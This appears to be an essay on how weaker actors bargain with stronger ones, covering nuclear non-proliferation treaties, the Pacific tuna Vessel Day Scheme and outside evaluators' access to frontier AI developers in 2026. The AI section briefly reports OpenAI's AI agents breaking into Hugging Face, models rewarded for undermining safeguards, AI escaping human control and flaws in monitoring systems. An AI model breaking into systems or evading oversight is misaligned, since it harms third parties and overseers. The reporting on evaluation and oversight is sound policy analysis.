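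American power helps to explain this outcome. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the end of the Cold War strengthened the American campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons. When there were two superpowers, a reluctant state could sometimes escape pressure from one by turning to the other. With only one left, this was much harder. But an indefinite treaty also had advantages for weak states, since a state worried about its neighbours may not want their promises to expire.

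In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India, a friendly state, from its export rules. Exporting countries had set up the group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and they later agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to states like India unless those states opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. The group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted at first but gave way under American pressure. India opened its civilian facilities to inspectors, kept its weapons and gained access to nuclear trade. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons to get the same access had reason to question what they had gained.

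There were earlier exceptions. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller found that when the United States failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, it asked them not to test or announce the weapons. They see this as a continuation of American policy by other means. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017), a collection of reviews, arguing that Washington made these deals because it had more urgent Cold War priorities. In both accounts, a country's treatment depended partly on its value to a superpower.

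The treaty lets any member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea, a poor and isolated state, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but SIPRI estimates that the country now has about 60 warheads.

Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the level power reactors use, which gave grounds for suspicion, but the treaty gives no state the right to enforce it by bombing.

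A government that compares the two cases might conclude that leaving the treaty and building a bomb is safer than staying in without one. Ukraine's experience seems to support that conclusion. In 1994 it agreed to send its Soviet warheads to Russia in exchange for assurances about its borders, but Russia violated those assurances in 2014. Joseph Nye, a political scientist and former American defence official, considered this lesson too simple in *Will the Ukraine War Fuel Nuclear Proliferation?* (Project Syndicate, 2022). Trying to build a bomb is also dangerous because, as Iran's experience shows, a country can be attacked before the bomb is ready.

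The dispute over Iran dominated the NPT's 2026 review conference in New York. After four weeks, diplomats from 130 states failed to agree on an eight-page final document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected this and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's inspected facilities. The conference president saw no consensus and never put the draft to the members.

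It was the third failure in a row. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a conference on the Middle Eastern zone, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. But Iran may not have been the only obstacle. The president said more than one section had caused difficulties, and in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) finds continuing divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and civilian nuclear technology.

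Consensus gives a weak state the same power to block a document as a strong one, and Iran used that power, but no state can use it to make the five nuclear-weapon states disarm. The failed conferences also left the treaty in force and every member's obligations unchanged.

The charge is therefore well founded when applied to the treaty's legal categories and enforcement, but weaker when applied to the number of warheads. It also overlooks how much freedom some weaker states had. North Korea left the treaty, India never joined it, and both have nuclear weapons.

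### A ban without exceptions

Many states without nuclear weapons eventually stopped waiting for the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to disarm. In July 2017, 122 countries voted at a United Nations conference to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nine nuclear-armed states did not attend, and they could not veto the treaty because the conference could decide by vote, whereas NPT review conferences decide by consensus.

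The ban treaty holds all its members to the same rules instead of dividing them into two classes. No member may make, keep, test, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on its territory. A state that has nuclear weapons can join if it agrees to destroy them. Two-thirds of the members can adopt an amendment.

The treaty's supporters also wanted to change how people think about nuclear weapons. Armed states usually discuss them as a source of stability managed by responsible governments. The campaign for the ban described what a nuclear explosion does to people, including people in countries that have no part in the war. In Morrison's terms, comparatively weak states were using framing power, which mostly helped industry in the Great Barrier Reef case. The treaty also requires members to help people harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, who had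 received little attention in arms control.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) entered into force in 2021. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) reports that 101 states support it and that its first review conference took nine decisions by consensus, months after the NPT members had failed to agree on anything. Agreement is easier, however, among countries that already oppose nuclear weapons and have none.

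The treaty created a law under which all members have equal duties, and a forum that the nuclear-armed states do not control. It has not reduced any arsenal. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither has any member of NATO, the American-led military alliance, so nearly all the countries it binds had already agreed under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its supporters hope that stigma will eventually change the behaviour of nuclear-armed states, as it did with some other weapons. There is little sign of this so far, and several arsenals are growing.

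### Collusion between rivals

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear-armed nations, according to Asialink's *The non-proliferation problem*. More than sixty years later there are nine. Restraint has lasted much better than he feared, but the gap does not measure what the treaty achieved, because Kennedy was describing a danger and some of the countries he had in mind might never have built a bomb.

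Researchers have usually explained the nuclear nonproliferation regime either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed unequal rules on everyone else, or as a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two explanations in a game-theoretic model. Coe and Vaynman argue that most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied voluntarily, while a few wanted the bomb regardless, and the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop them. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at other states' expense.

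Some invented numbers show why both parts are necessary. Suppose that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 100 to each superpower, and that coercing one determined state costs 20. With eight determined states, the total cost is

8 × 20 = 160.

One superpower acting alone would lose 60. If the two split the cost, each bears 80 and gains 20 overall. But with 40 determined states, the cost would be 800, and even half would be far too much for either superpower. The superpowers therefore have to cooperate, and most other states have to comply without being forced.

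Sharing the cost was only one reason for the superpowers to collude. Each also had to trust that the other would not arm its own allies in the meantime. According to Coe and Vaynman, until well into the 1960s both superpowers saw advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. Both changed their minds after France and China acquired the bomb and became much harder to manage as allies. A wish for control may also have mattered. Brookings observes that American officials quietly recognised that more nuclear powers would make it harder for Washington to shape events.

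The negotiations fit this account well. In the early 1960s the United States was planning a nuclear force to share with its European allies, and the Soviet Union feared this would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the two governments settled the matter between themselves from 1964 to 1966, which opened the way to the treaty. The United States also pressured West Germany directly. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* concludes from West Germany's history that a promise of protection may not be enough to keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, and that the patron may also have to threaten to abandon it.

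Coe and Vaynman also tested their theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. The data supported the theory's predictions, and Coe and Vaynman concluded that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, likewise emphasises cooperation among the powerful, arguing that if suppliers do not act as a cartel, more of them enter the market and compete for buyers, which makes the technology easier to obtain.

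Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts this explanation of why they started. In his view, the Soviet Union worried mainly about Germany, and the United States changed course once Soviet missiles could reach it and both sides needed a stable Europe. He also objects that the model divides states into nuclear and non-nuclear and cannot explain why a superpower opposed a country's programme at one time but tolerated it at another. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union criticised India's opposition to the treaty because it feared West Germany would follow India's example. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed the treaty, and Moscow did not complain about the test.

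The theory was also built for two superpowers. In the same forum, Macdonald asks what will happen if the United States can no longer afford to enforce the rules, and whether China would cooperate as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding the cooperation the system depended on.

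If Coe and Vaynman are right, strong states depended on weak ones here as well, because they could coerce a handful of states only if the rest complied without being forced. This gave a single weak country little leverage, unlike a group of downstream farmers who refuse to dig. Weak states would have had to threaten to leave together, and in 1995 they gave up their best chance to do so.

### What weaker states gain from one another

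Another explanation is that states benefit when their neighbours do not build a bomb. Ireland, a non-nuclear state outside any military alliance, proposed a United Nations resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. FAS's *Fighting Proliferation* argues that Ireland's reasoning did not require the superpowers to compensate other states for their restraint, because each additional nuclear power would increase the risk of an accidental war or of one that drew in others, and every country would benefit from preventing that.

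Suppose two neighbouring countries each decide whether to build a bomb. If neither does, each gets 3. If both do, each gets 1, because they have spent heavily and are no safer. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country does better without the bomb if it expects its neighbour to refrain (3 instead of 2), but should build one if it expects its neighbour to build (1 instead of 0). Inspections are valuable here because they reassure both sides. But if being the only armed state is worth 4, a country will want to build whether or not its neighbour does.

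Kaplow (2014) argues that states consider how well the whole regime has worked before deciding whether to comply, because they give up weapons in return for similar restraint by others. A good record encourages compliance, which keeps the record good, while a few visible failures could have the opposite effect.

Latin America provides some of the best evidence for this view. Its governments opened their own treaty for a nuclear-weapon-free zone for signature in February 1967, more than a year before the NPT. Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, later set up a joint agency to inspect each other. The same logic worked in the other direction in South Asia, where Pakistan pursued the bomb because India had one. Both cases are harder to explain as the work of the superpowers alone, although Washington did put pressure on Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan.

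Nye (2025), in *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?*, argues that most states accept some inequality in weapons because the alternative, an "anarchic equality" in which anyone may arm, is more dangerous. Many governments may well think this way, but the argument leaves out the equality that the ban treaty's supporters want, in which nobody has nuclear weapons.

The two explanations are largely compatible. A country can refrain for its own security and still need assurance that someone will stop a neighbour for whom being the only armed state is worth 4. The superpowers did much of this policing for decades, and where they tolerated a weapons programme, as with Israel, a new arsenal appeared. Restraint largely held under this arrangement, and the inequality persisted.

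It is disputed whether nuclear restraint depended on inequality between states. Countries such as West Germany and Japan chose not to build nuclear weapons partly because American ones protected them, which suggests that some states had to keep theirs. But much of the pressure on states determined to build them consisted of threats to withhold aid, trade or technology, which a government without nuclear weapons can also make. The strongest states' arsenals also gave others a reason to arm, as China's did for India. Nobody can determine whether these arsenals did more to discourage or to encourage proliferation, because there is no version of the Cold War without nuclear superpowers to compare with.

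## Small island states and the Pacific tuna fishery

Eight Pacific island states have bargained as a group over tuna much more successfully than the countries without nuclear weapons, which gave up their best chance to do so in 1995. Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands, Kiribati, Tuvalu, Nauru, Palau, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia signed the Nauru Agreement in 1982 and are known as the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA). The fleets seeking their tuna came mainly from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Today the eight states limit how many days those fleets may fish in their waters and charge for each day.

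Most of the catch is skipjack, the most common canned tuna. Purse seiners catch it by setting a large net around a school and pulling the bottom closed.

### From unlimited access to a limit on days

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, also from 1982, confirmed that coastal states have sovereign rights over the fish within 200 nautical miles of their shores. Kiribati's zone covers 3.5 million square kilometres. According to *Fishing for Success* (Aqorau 2019), these rights earned the islands little for decades. Transform Aqorau, a lawyer from Solomon Islands, later ran the PNA's office, so he is describing his own side's achievements.

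The early access agreements set almost no limits on catches or fishing days. Fees depended on the catches that fishing companies reported, usually 45 days late. A ship might owe Papua New Guinea nothing because it reported two weeks of fruitless searching in the country's waters, two hauls on the high seas, two more fruitless weeks and then a full hold.

Japan also played the island countries off against each other, and this was a large part of why they formed their own group. American officials flew to Nauru to try to talk them out of signing. Three of the eight were still United States trust territories, but they signed anyway. Devpolicy Blog's *Fishing for success* (2020), a review of Aqorau's book, suggests that such obstruction annoyed the members and strengthened their resolve.

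Their first limit, the Palau Arrangement, took effect in 1995 and capped the number of purse seiners at 205, with 181 places for foreign fleets and only 24 for domestic or locally based ships. Members had hoped that fleets would compete for the scarce places and pay more. But the foreign places belonged to particular fleets, which presumably had little need to outbid anyone, and total revenue stayed at around US$60 million a year.

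In 2000 the economist Gerry Geen recommended limiting fishing days instead, and members decided to allocate the days to themselves rather than to foreign fleets. They needed the new regional tuna commission to accept the plan. At its first meeting, in 2004, New Zealand opposed the plan because its industry wanted to avoid paying for licences. Papua New Guinea agreed to stop publicly attacking Japan over another dispute, and Japan stayed silent. New Zealand got a measure it wanted on albacore, another tuna species, and dropped its opposition. The Vessel Day Scheme began on 1 December 2007, according to PNA (2010).

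### How the Vessel Day Scheme works

PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025) contains the current rules for purse seiners. The scheme works as follows:

1. Each year the members agree on the total number of days that purse seiners may fish in their zones, taking scientific and economic advice into account.
2. They divide the total among themselves with a formula that they keep confidential.
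3. Each member sells its days to fishing companies or fleets. The members have also set a minimum price.
4. A day of searching counts as a fishing day even if the ship catches nothing. Ships longer than 80 metres use up one and a half days for each day they fish, and those under 50 metres use up half a day.
5. Members may transfer days to each other or pool them. Unused days expire at the end of the year.
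6. Every ship transmits its position by satellite at least once an hour and its catch data once a day. Observers on board provide a check, for example when a captain says that a day was spent cleaning nets.
7. A member that exceeds its allocation by fewer than 100 days loses the same number the next year. For larger excesses it loses 120 percent, so going over by 200 days costs 240.

The ship that searched for four weeks without reporting a catch would now use up 28 days. At US$8,000 each, that is US$224,000.

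The minimum price rose from US$5,000 a day in about 2013 to US$6,000 by February 2014. Saving Seafood reports that the members set it at US$8,000 for 2015 and 2016. By 2019, according to Aqorau, most days sold for between US$10,000 and US$14,000. He and his colleagues had suggested a default of US$1,000 when the scheme was being designed.

### Revenue, catches and stocks

According to Samoa News' *PNA'S fisheries management triples revenue to its Pacific members*, companies caught tuna worth US$1.9 billion in 2010, and PNA members received US$60 million, about 3 percent of that. By 2012 the catch was worth just over US$3 billion and the members received US$229 million. If their share had stayed the same, they would have received about US$95 million, so higher fish prices and larger catches explain only a small part of the increase.

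Devpolicy Blog's *Pacific tuna fisheries* (2016), an interview with Aqorau, puts revenue at US$357 million in 2015. Revenue reached around US$500 million in 2019, but growth seems to have stalled since then. Scoop's *Forum Leaders Updated On Pacific Fisheries And Security Cooperation To Protect Tuna* reports a September 2025 estimate, also around US$500 million a year in access revenue, from the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency, which has more members than the PNA.

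The western and central Pacific has the world's largest tuna fishery. Vidal, Ruaia and Heather (2026) estimate in *Overview of Tuna Fisheries in the Western and Central Pacific Ocean* that the region, which includes Indonesia and the Philippines, produced 2.59 million tonnes of tuna in 2025, or 49 percent of the world's catch. The waters of the PNA members and Tokelau, which takes part in the scheme, supplied an average of 1.4 million tonnes a year from 2013 to 2017, or 55 percent of the regional catch and more than a quarter of the world's.

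Ligaiula reports that scientists told the regional commission in December 2025 that the main tuna stocks were healthy, even after a record catch in 2024. The scientists were more worried about other species that the fishery affects, including oceanic whitetip sharks, which remain depleted.

The scheme probably helped, but it wasn't the only cause. It limits fishing days rather than tonnes caught, and a better-equipped ship may catch more in a day. Across the region, purse seiners fished fewer days after 2010, yet their catch in 2024 was the largest ever. The members call growth in a day's fishing power "effort creep", and their rules require them to review it every year. The regional commission also limits fishing, partly by writing the PNA's scheme into its own measures.

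### Why small states could set the price

The islands' property rights came from international law, so no fishing power could abolish them on its own, whereas a president could suspend the powers of the local committees on Lake Victoria. When Japan objected to the Palau Arrangement in the early 1990s, Aqorau, then an official in Solomon Islands, replied that the members did not need Japan's agreement to manage fishing in their own zones. But the members had held these rights for decades while earning only about US$60 million a year, because they let in almost everyone who applied.

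The fleets also depended on the islands for access, but much more on the group than on any one member. In the 1980s Papua New Guinea raised its fee to 6 percent of the value of the catch, compared with about 5 percent elsewhere. The Japanese fleet left and stayed away for almost 18 years. It could do this because it had access to neighbouring waters. Japan later returned under the Vessel Day Scheme, when the neighbours were limiting and pricing access too.

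The fleets could also fall back on the high seas, which belong to nobody and include several areas between the members' zones. The members used access to their own waters as leverage to stop purse seiners from fishing in these areas. According to Aqorau, all of the purse seiners' effort moved into the members' zones when the closure took effect in 2010. The fleets then had much less to gain from refusing to buy days.

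Unity also mattered. Aqorau credits it for the higher payments in a quote in PNA (2014), but in his book he objects to commentators who think that working together is enough, and points to the design of the scheme. A hypothetical example shows why the design matters. Suppose that fleets want 150 fishing days and will pay up to US$10,000 for each, and that two countries sell days without limits. If both charge US$10,000, each sells 75 days and earns US$750,000. If one cuts its price to US$9,000, it can sell all 150 days and earn US$1,350,000. The other then has to cut its price further, and the fleets pay less.

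If each country is limited to 70 days, both can sell them all at US$10,000 a day and earn US$700,000 each. A country that cuts its price to US$9,000 still has only 70 days to sell, so it earns US$630,000. The limit removes most of the temptation to undercut a neighbour, as long as the fleets want more days than are for sale. If demand falls to 100 days, undercutting becomes profitable again, and a minimum price is most useful then.

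The members also had to be able to detect breaches. Officials can check a ship's position much more easily than its catch, so selling days removed much of the advantage of false catch reports. The members can also check on each other through a shared information system, which, according to FiskerForum, shows how many days each country has used and how many remain. Satellite monitoring made the limit enforceable, but it did not raise the price by itself, since it existed before the Vessel Day Scheme, when revenue was still low.

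It is hard to say how much each of these four conditions contributed, because several things changed at about the time revenue began to rise sharply in 2010, two years after the scheme started. The high-seas pockets closed, and the members opened and funded their own office. They had previously relied on the Forum Fisheries Agency, whose main donors were Australia, New Zealand and the European Union. Aqorau, a former deputy head of the agency, writes that some donors paid for development in the islands while protecting their own fishing vessels. The evidence is strongest for the members' combined control over access, because Papua New Guinea had tried to raise its fee alone and failed.

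### Where their bargaining power ends

PNA members control access to their own zones, but tuna swim out of them. In one month in late 2025, the high seas supplied about 20 percent of the purse seine catch (PNA, 2025). The members need the regional commission to limit fishing there, and the large fishing powers have seats on that commission. The members have also reopened the eastern high seas to fishing, which they had once closed.

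Aid complicates the bargaining. American ships fish under a treaty with the Pacific islands, and the United States government provides economic assistance under a related agreement. The treaty's renewal raised the government's contribution from US$21 million to US$60 million a year. *FFA Receives US$60 Million From The US Under Economic Assistance Agreement* (Scoop, 2025) reports that the islands received the payment for 2024 only in August 2025. *Pacific Island parties receive $50.4 million under US Tuna Treaty* (Ganivatu, 2026) describes a further payment in August 2026, the second that year. A government that gives aid can delay or withhold it for reasons unrelated to fish, which could make a small country reluctant to offend it.

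Separate deals could also weaken the island states' joint bargaining position. The Republic of Kiribati's *Fishing License Revenues in Kiribati* (2026) notes that the price of a fishing day differs between agreements. China, South Korea and Taiwan together provide about two-thirds of the country's fishing fees, so losing one of them would hurt. Kiribati did hold out against the European Union, which objected to the Vessel Day Scheme. Their talks stalled in 2017, and the European Union accepted the scheme in 2023. But European ships pay only a marginal share of Kiribati's fees, so waiting put little of its revenue at risk.

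The PNA's members quarrel among themselves. Kiribati angered the others in the early 2000s when it licensed 11 European ships that did not fit under the old limit. The members have constantly argued over the division of days, and Aqorau recalls threats to leave and one walk-out. At a meeting in 2012, the head of Papua New Guinea's fisheries authority, who had helped to found the PNA's office, nearly threw a mobile phone at Aqorau. Friendships between officials, who often settled disagreements over drinks after meetings, seem to have held the group together when the rules alone might not have.

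Tuna also move with the temperature of the sea. In El Niño years, warm water spreads east and skipjack follow it into Kiribati's zone. In La Niña years they tend to stay further west. Kiribati's figures show how much this matters:

| Year | Tuna catch in Kiribati's waters (tonnes) | Value of the catch (US$) | Fees as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 690,000 | 1,030 million | 15.4 percent |
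| 2020 | 354,000 | 535 million | 26.5 percent |
| 2023 | 590,000 | 1,143 million | 12.7 percent |
| 2024 | 260,000 | 444 million | 29.8 percent |

Kiribati's share was high in 2024 because the value of the catch fell by 61 percent while fees fell by only 2 percent in Australian dollars, the currency Kiribati uses. The high share does not mean that Kiribati had become a better negotiator. Fleets pay for days whether or not they find fish, so they bore most of that year's loss. Trading days spreads the remaining risk, since a country with few fish can transfer days to one with many.

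Neither protection would last if the tuna moved permanently out of members' zones, whose boundaries are fixed. Fleets would stop paying high prices for fishing days there, and members could not sell days on the high seas. PINA (2026) reports that the regional commission has warned of growing uncertainty from climate change and shifting fishing patterns.

### Who receives the money at home

All of this concerns bargaining between states. Fishing fees go to national treasuries, and in Kiribati they made up nearly 80 percent of government revenue in 2015, although the share has since fallen. The head of the Forum Fisheries Agency stressed that the money funds education and health, and said that the region's tuna industries employ more than 26,000 Pacific islanders (Houanihau 2025, *Tuna revenue fund education & health*). Revenue and job totals do not show whether a poor household on an outer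 island gained as much as an official's family in the capital. To test for elite capture, a researcher would have to follow the money through national budgets, as Alatas and colleagues followed welfare benefits to households in Indonesia.

The question is becoming more important as the members move from selling access to owning fleets. MIMRA (2025), the Marshall Islands' fisheries authority, describes plans to secure a much greater share of the fishery through domestic development. Pacific island fleets had 167 purse seiners in 2025, while the fleets of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States had shrunk to 70 by 2024. The island total includes ships that Papua New Guinea charters, so an island fleet's catch does not necessarily enrich islanders. Some domestic ships have received preferential access and tax breaks. These benefits may help local companies compete with larger foreign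 ones, but they also let well-connected owners capture part of what the islands won from the fishing powers.

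## AI companies, governments and outside evaluators in 2026

The Pacific island states can charge for tuna because they decide who enters their waters. With frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), the companies that build the systems control access. Outside researchers who want to check whether a system is dangerous need the developer's permission to read internal records and talk to staff, and the developer often has a say in what they publish.

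No single body governs frontier AI. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write their own safety policies, and outside evaluators test their models. American regulators and states investigate or sue the companies, while groups of governments issue declarations. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a more deliberate polycentric system, with checks and balances among people, states, companies and AI systems. The present system grew piecemeal, and its members differ enormously in money, knowledge and legal power.

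### What the developers share

Protection from dangerous AI is hard to withhold from anyone. If a developer stops its model from attacking computer networks, people who have never used the model are safer too. One person's safety also doesn't reduce anyone else's, so safety is, strictly speaking, a public good and not a commons. The commons is the amount of risk the world can tolerate, which developers use up much as farms and ports along the Great Barrier Reef use up the water's capacity to absorb runoff.

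Hardin's reasoning about the pasture applies to AI developers. Suppose a company gains 10 by cutting two months of testing, and the added risk does 40 in harm to the world on average. If the company's owners and staff bear a tenth of that harm, they lose 4 and gain 6 overall, while the world as a whole is 30 worse off. Every other developer has the same incentive to cut testing.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so OpenAI's mistake also harmed another company. One careless developer can do such damage however careful the others are. A restraint therefore has to cover every developer whose models are capable enough to be dangerous, and the number of such developers depends on how far the rest are behind the leaders.

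### A lead of a few months

The gap may be small. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. However, a developer has an interest in appearing close to the leaders.

DeepSeek's estimate implies that it would have caught up within about three to six months if the leading companies had stopped then and it had kept its pace. Followers might slow down without a leader to learn from, but restraint among two or three companies would still gain only limited time.

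The short lead also helps companies argue against regulation. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that industry actors warn that compliance costs will drive development to countries with looser rules. This is framing power, the ability to shape what people see as the problem. The warning may be partly true, but it also serves companies that don't want the rules.

DeepSeek could presumably compare its model only with those that other companies had released, but those companies also have unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a non-profit evaluator, examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Outsiders without such access can't measure how far ahead those models are.

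### Who lets the evaluators in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

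Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks.

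OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
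|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Much like that of the company's own risk teams | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
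| What the evaluator may say about this | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | What OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. It approves which Transluce employees take part, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn least about these models, which are already the least known to outsiders. However, the full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot.

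Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also restrict its use of conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also inform OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. That could discourage a worried employee from speaking, much as a tenant in Nepal might hesitate to oppose his landlord on a forest committee.

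Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise, but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

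The companies have power by design in their formal authority over their models and offices, and pragmatic power in their discretion over requests, staff lists and redactions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's comparison with government bank examiners leaves out their main source of strength, which is that a bank cannot make them leave. Under Ostrom's fourth principle, monitors are users themselves or answer to users, but the companies choose these monitors, and most of the people exposed to the risk have no say.

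The agreements still let outsiders examine how models are trained, which they could hardly do before. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research showing that AI regulation concentrates on later stages, such as deployment, after developers have made the main design choices. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training rewards models for undermining their safeguards. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.

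### What Anthropic withheld

METR had already spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

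METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, state that there were redactions, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But readers can't check most of the evidence behind the estimate of acceleration. This matters because the result depends on which models are included. One of METR's calculations gives 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times when every developer's models are included.

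For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right was much broader than the preset categories it had announced three weeks earlier, so this case shows little about how the narrower terms will work.

Anthropic has said that it keeps some information secret because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. It described the redactions in METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Safety is a plausible reason for such redactions, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could make the race faster. But they also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which motive mattered more.

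Secrecy also affected how the public understood one of Anthropic's safety thresholds. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that exceeding two seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

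The public sentence matched the central estimate, but readers could not see how close that estimate was to the threshold. Anthropic used framing power when it worded the sentence, and pragmatic power when it judged whether its own threshold applied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

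METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-driven acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work may have hastened this statement, but the company had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Even full access would not settle every dispute. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. By contrast, an auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on what the numbers mean. Where experts still disagree about methods, she wants the evidence to be public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal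 AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face also stresses expertise and repeatable tests alongside access.

### Evidence against capture

Companies that write the rules, choose the monitors and edit the results have a great deal of control. As in the Indonesian and Sierra Leonean villages, this control does not prove capture, and several events in 2026 are evidence against capture.

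METR has criticised companies that give it access. METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative. METR expected the company to correct the public version. It agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR has also publicly reported that one of its staff found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

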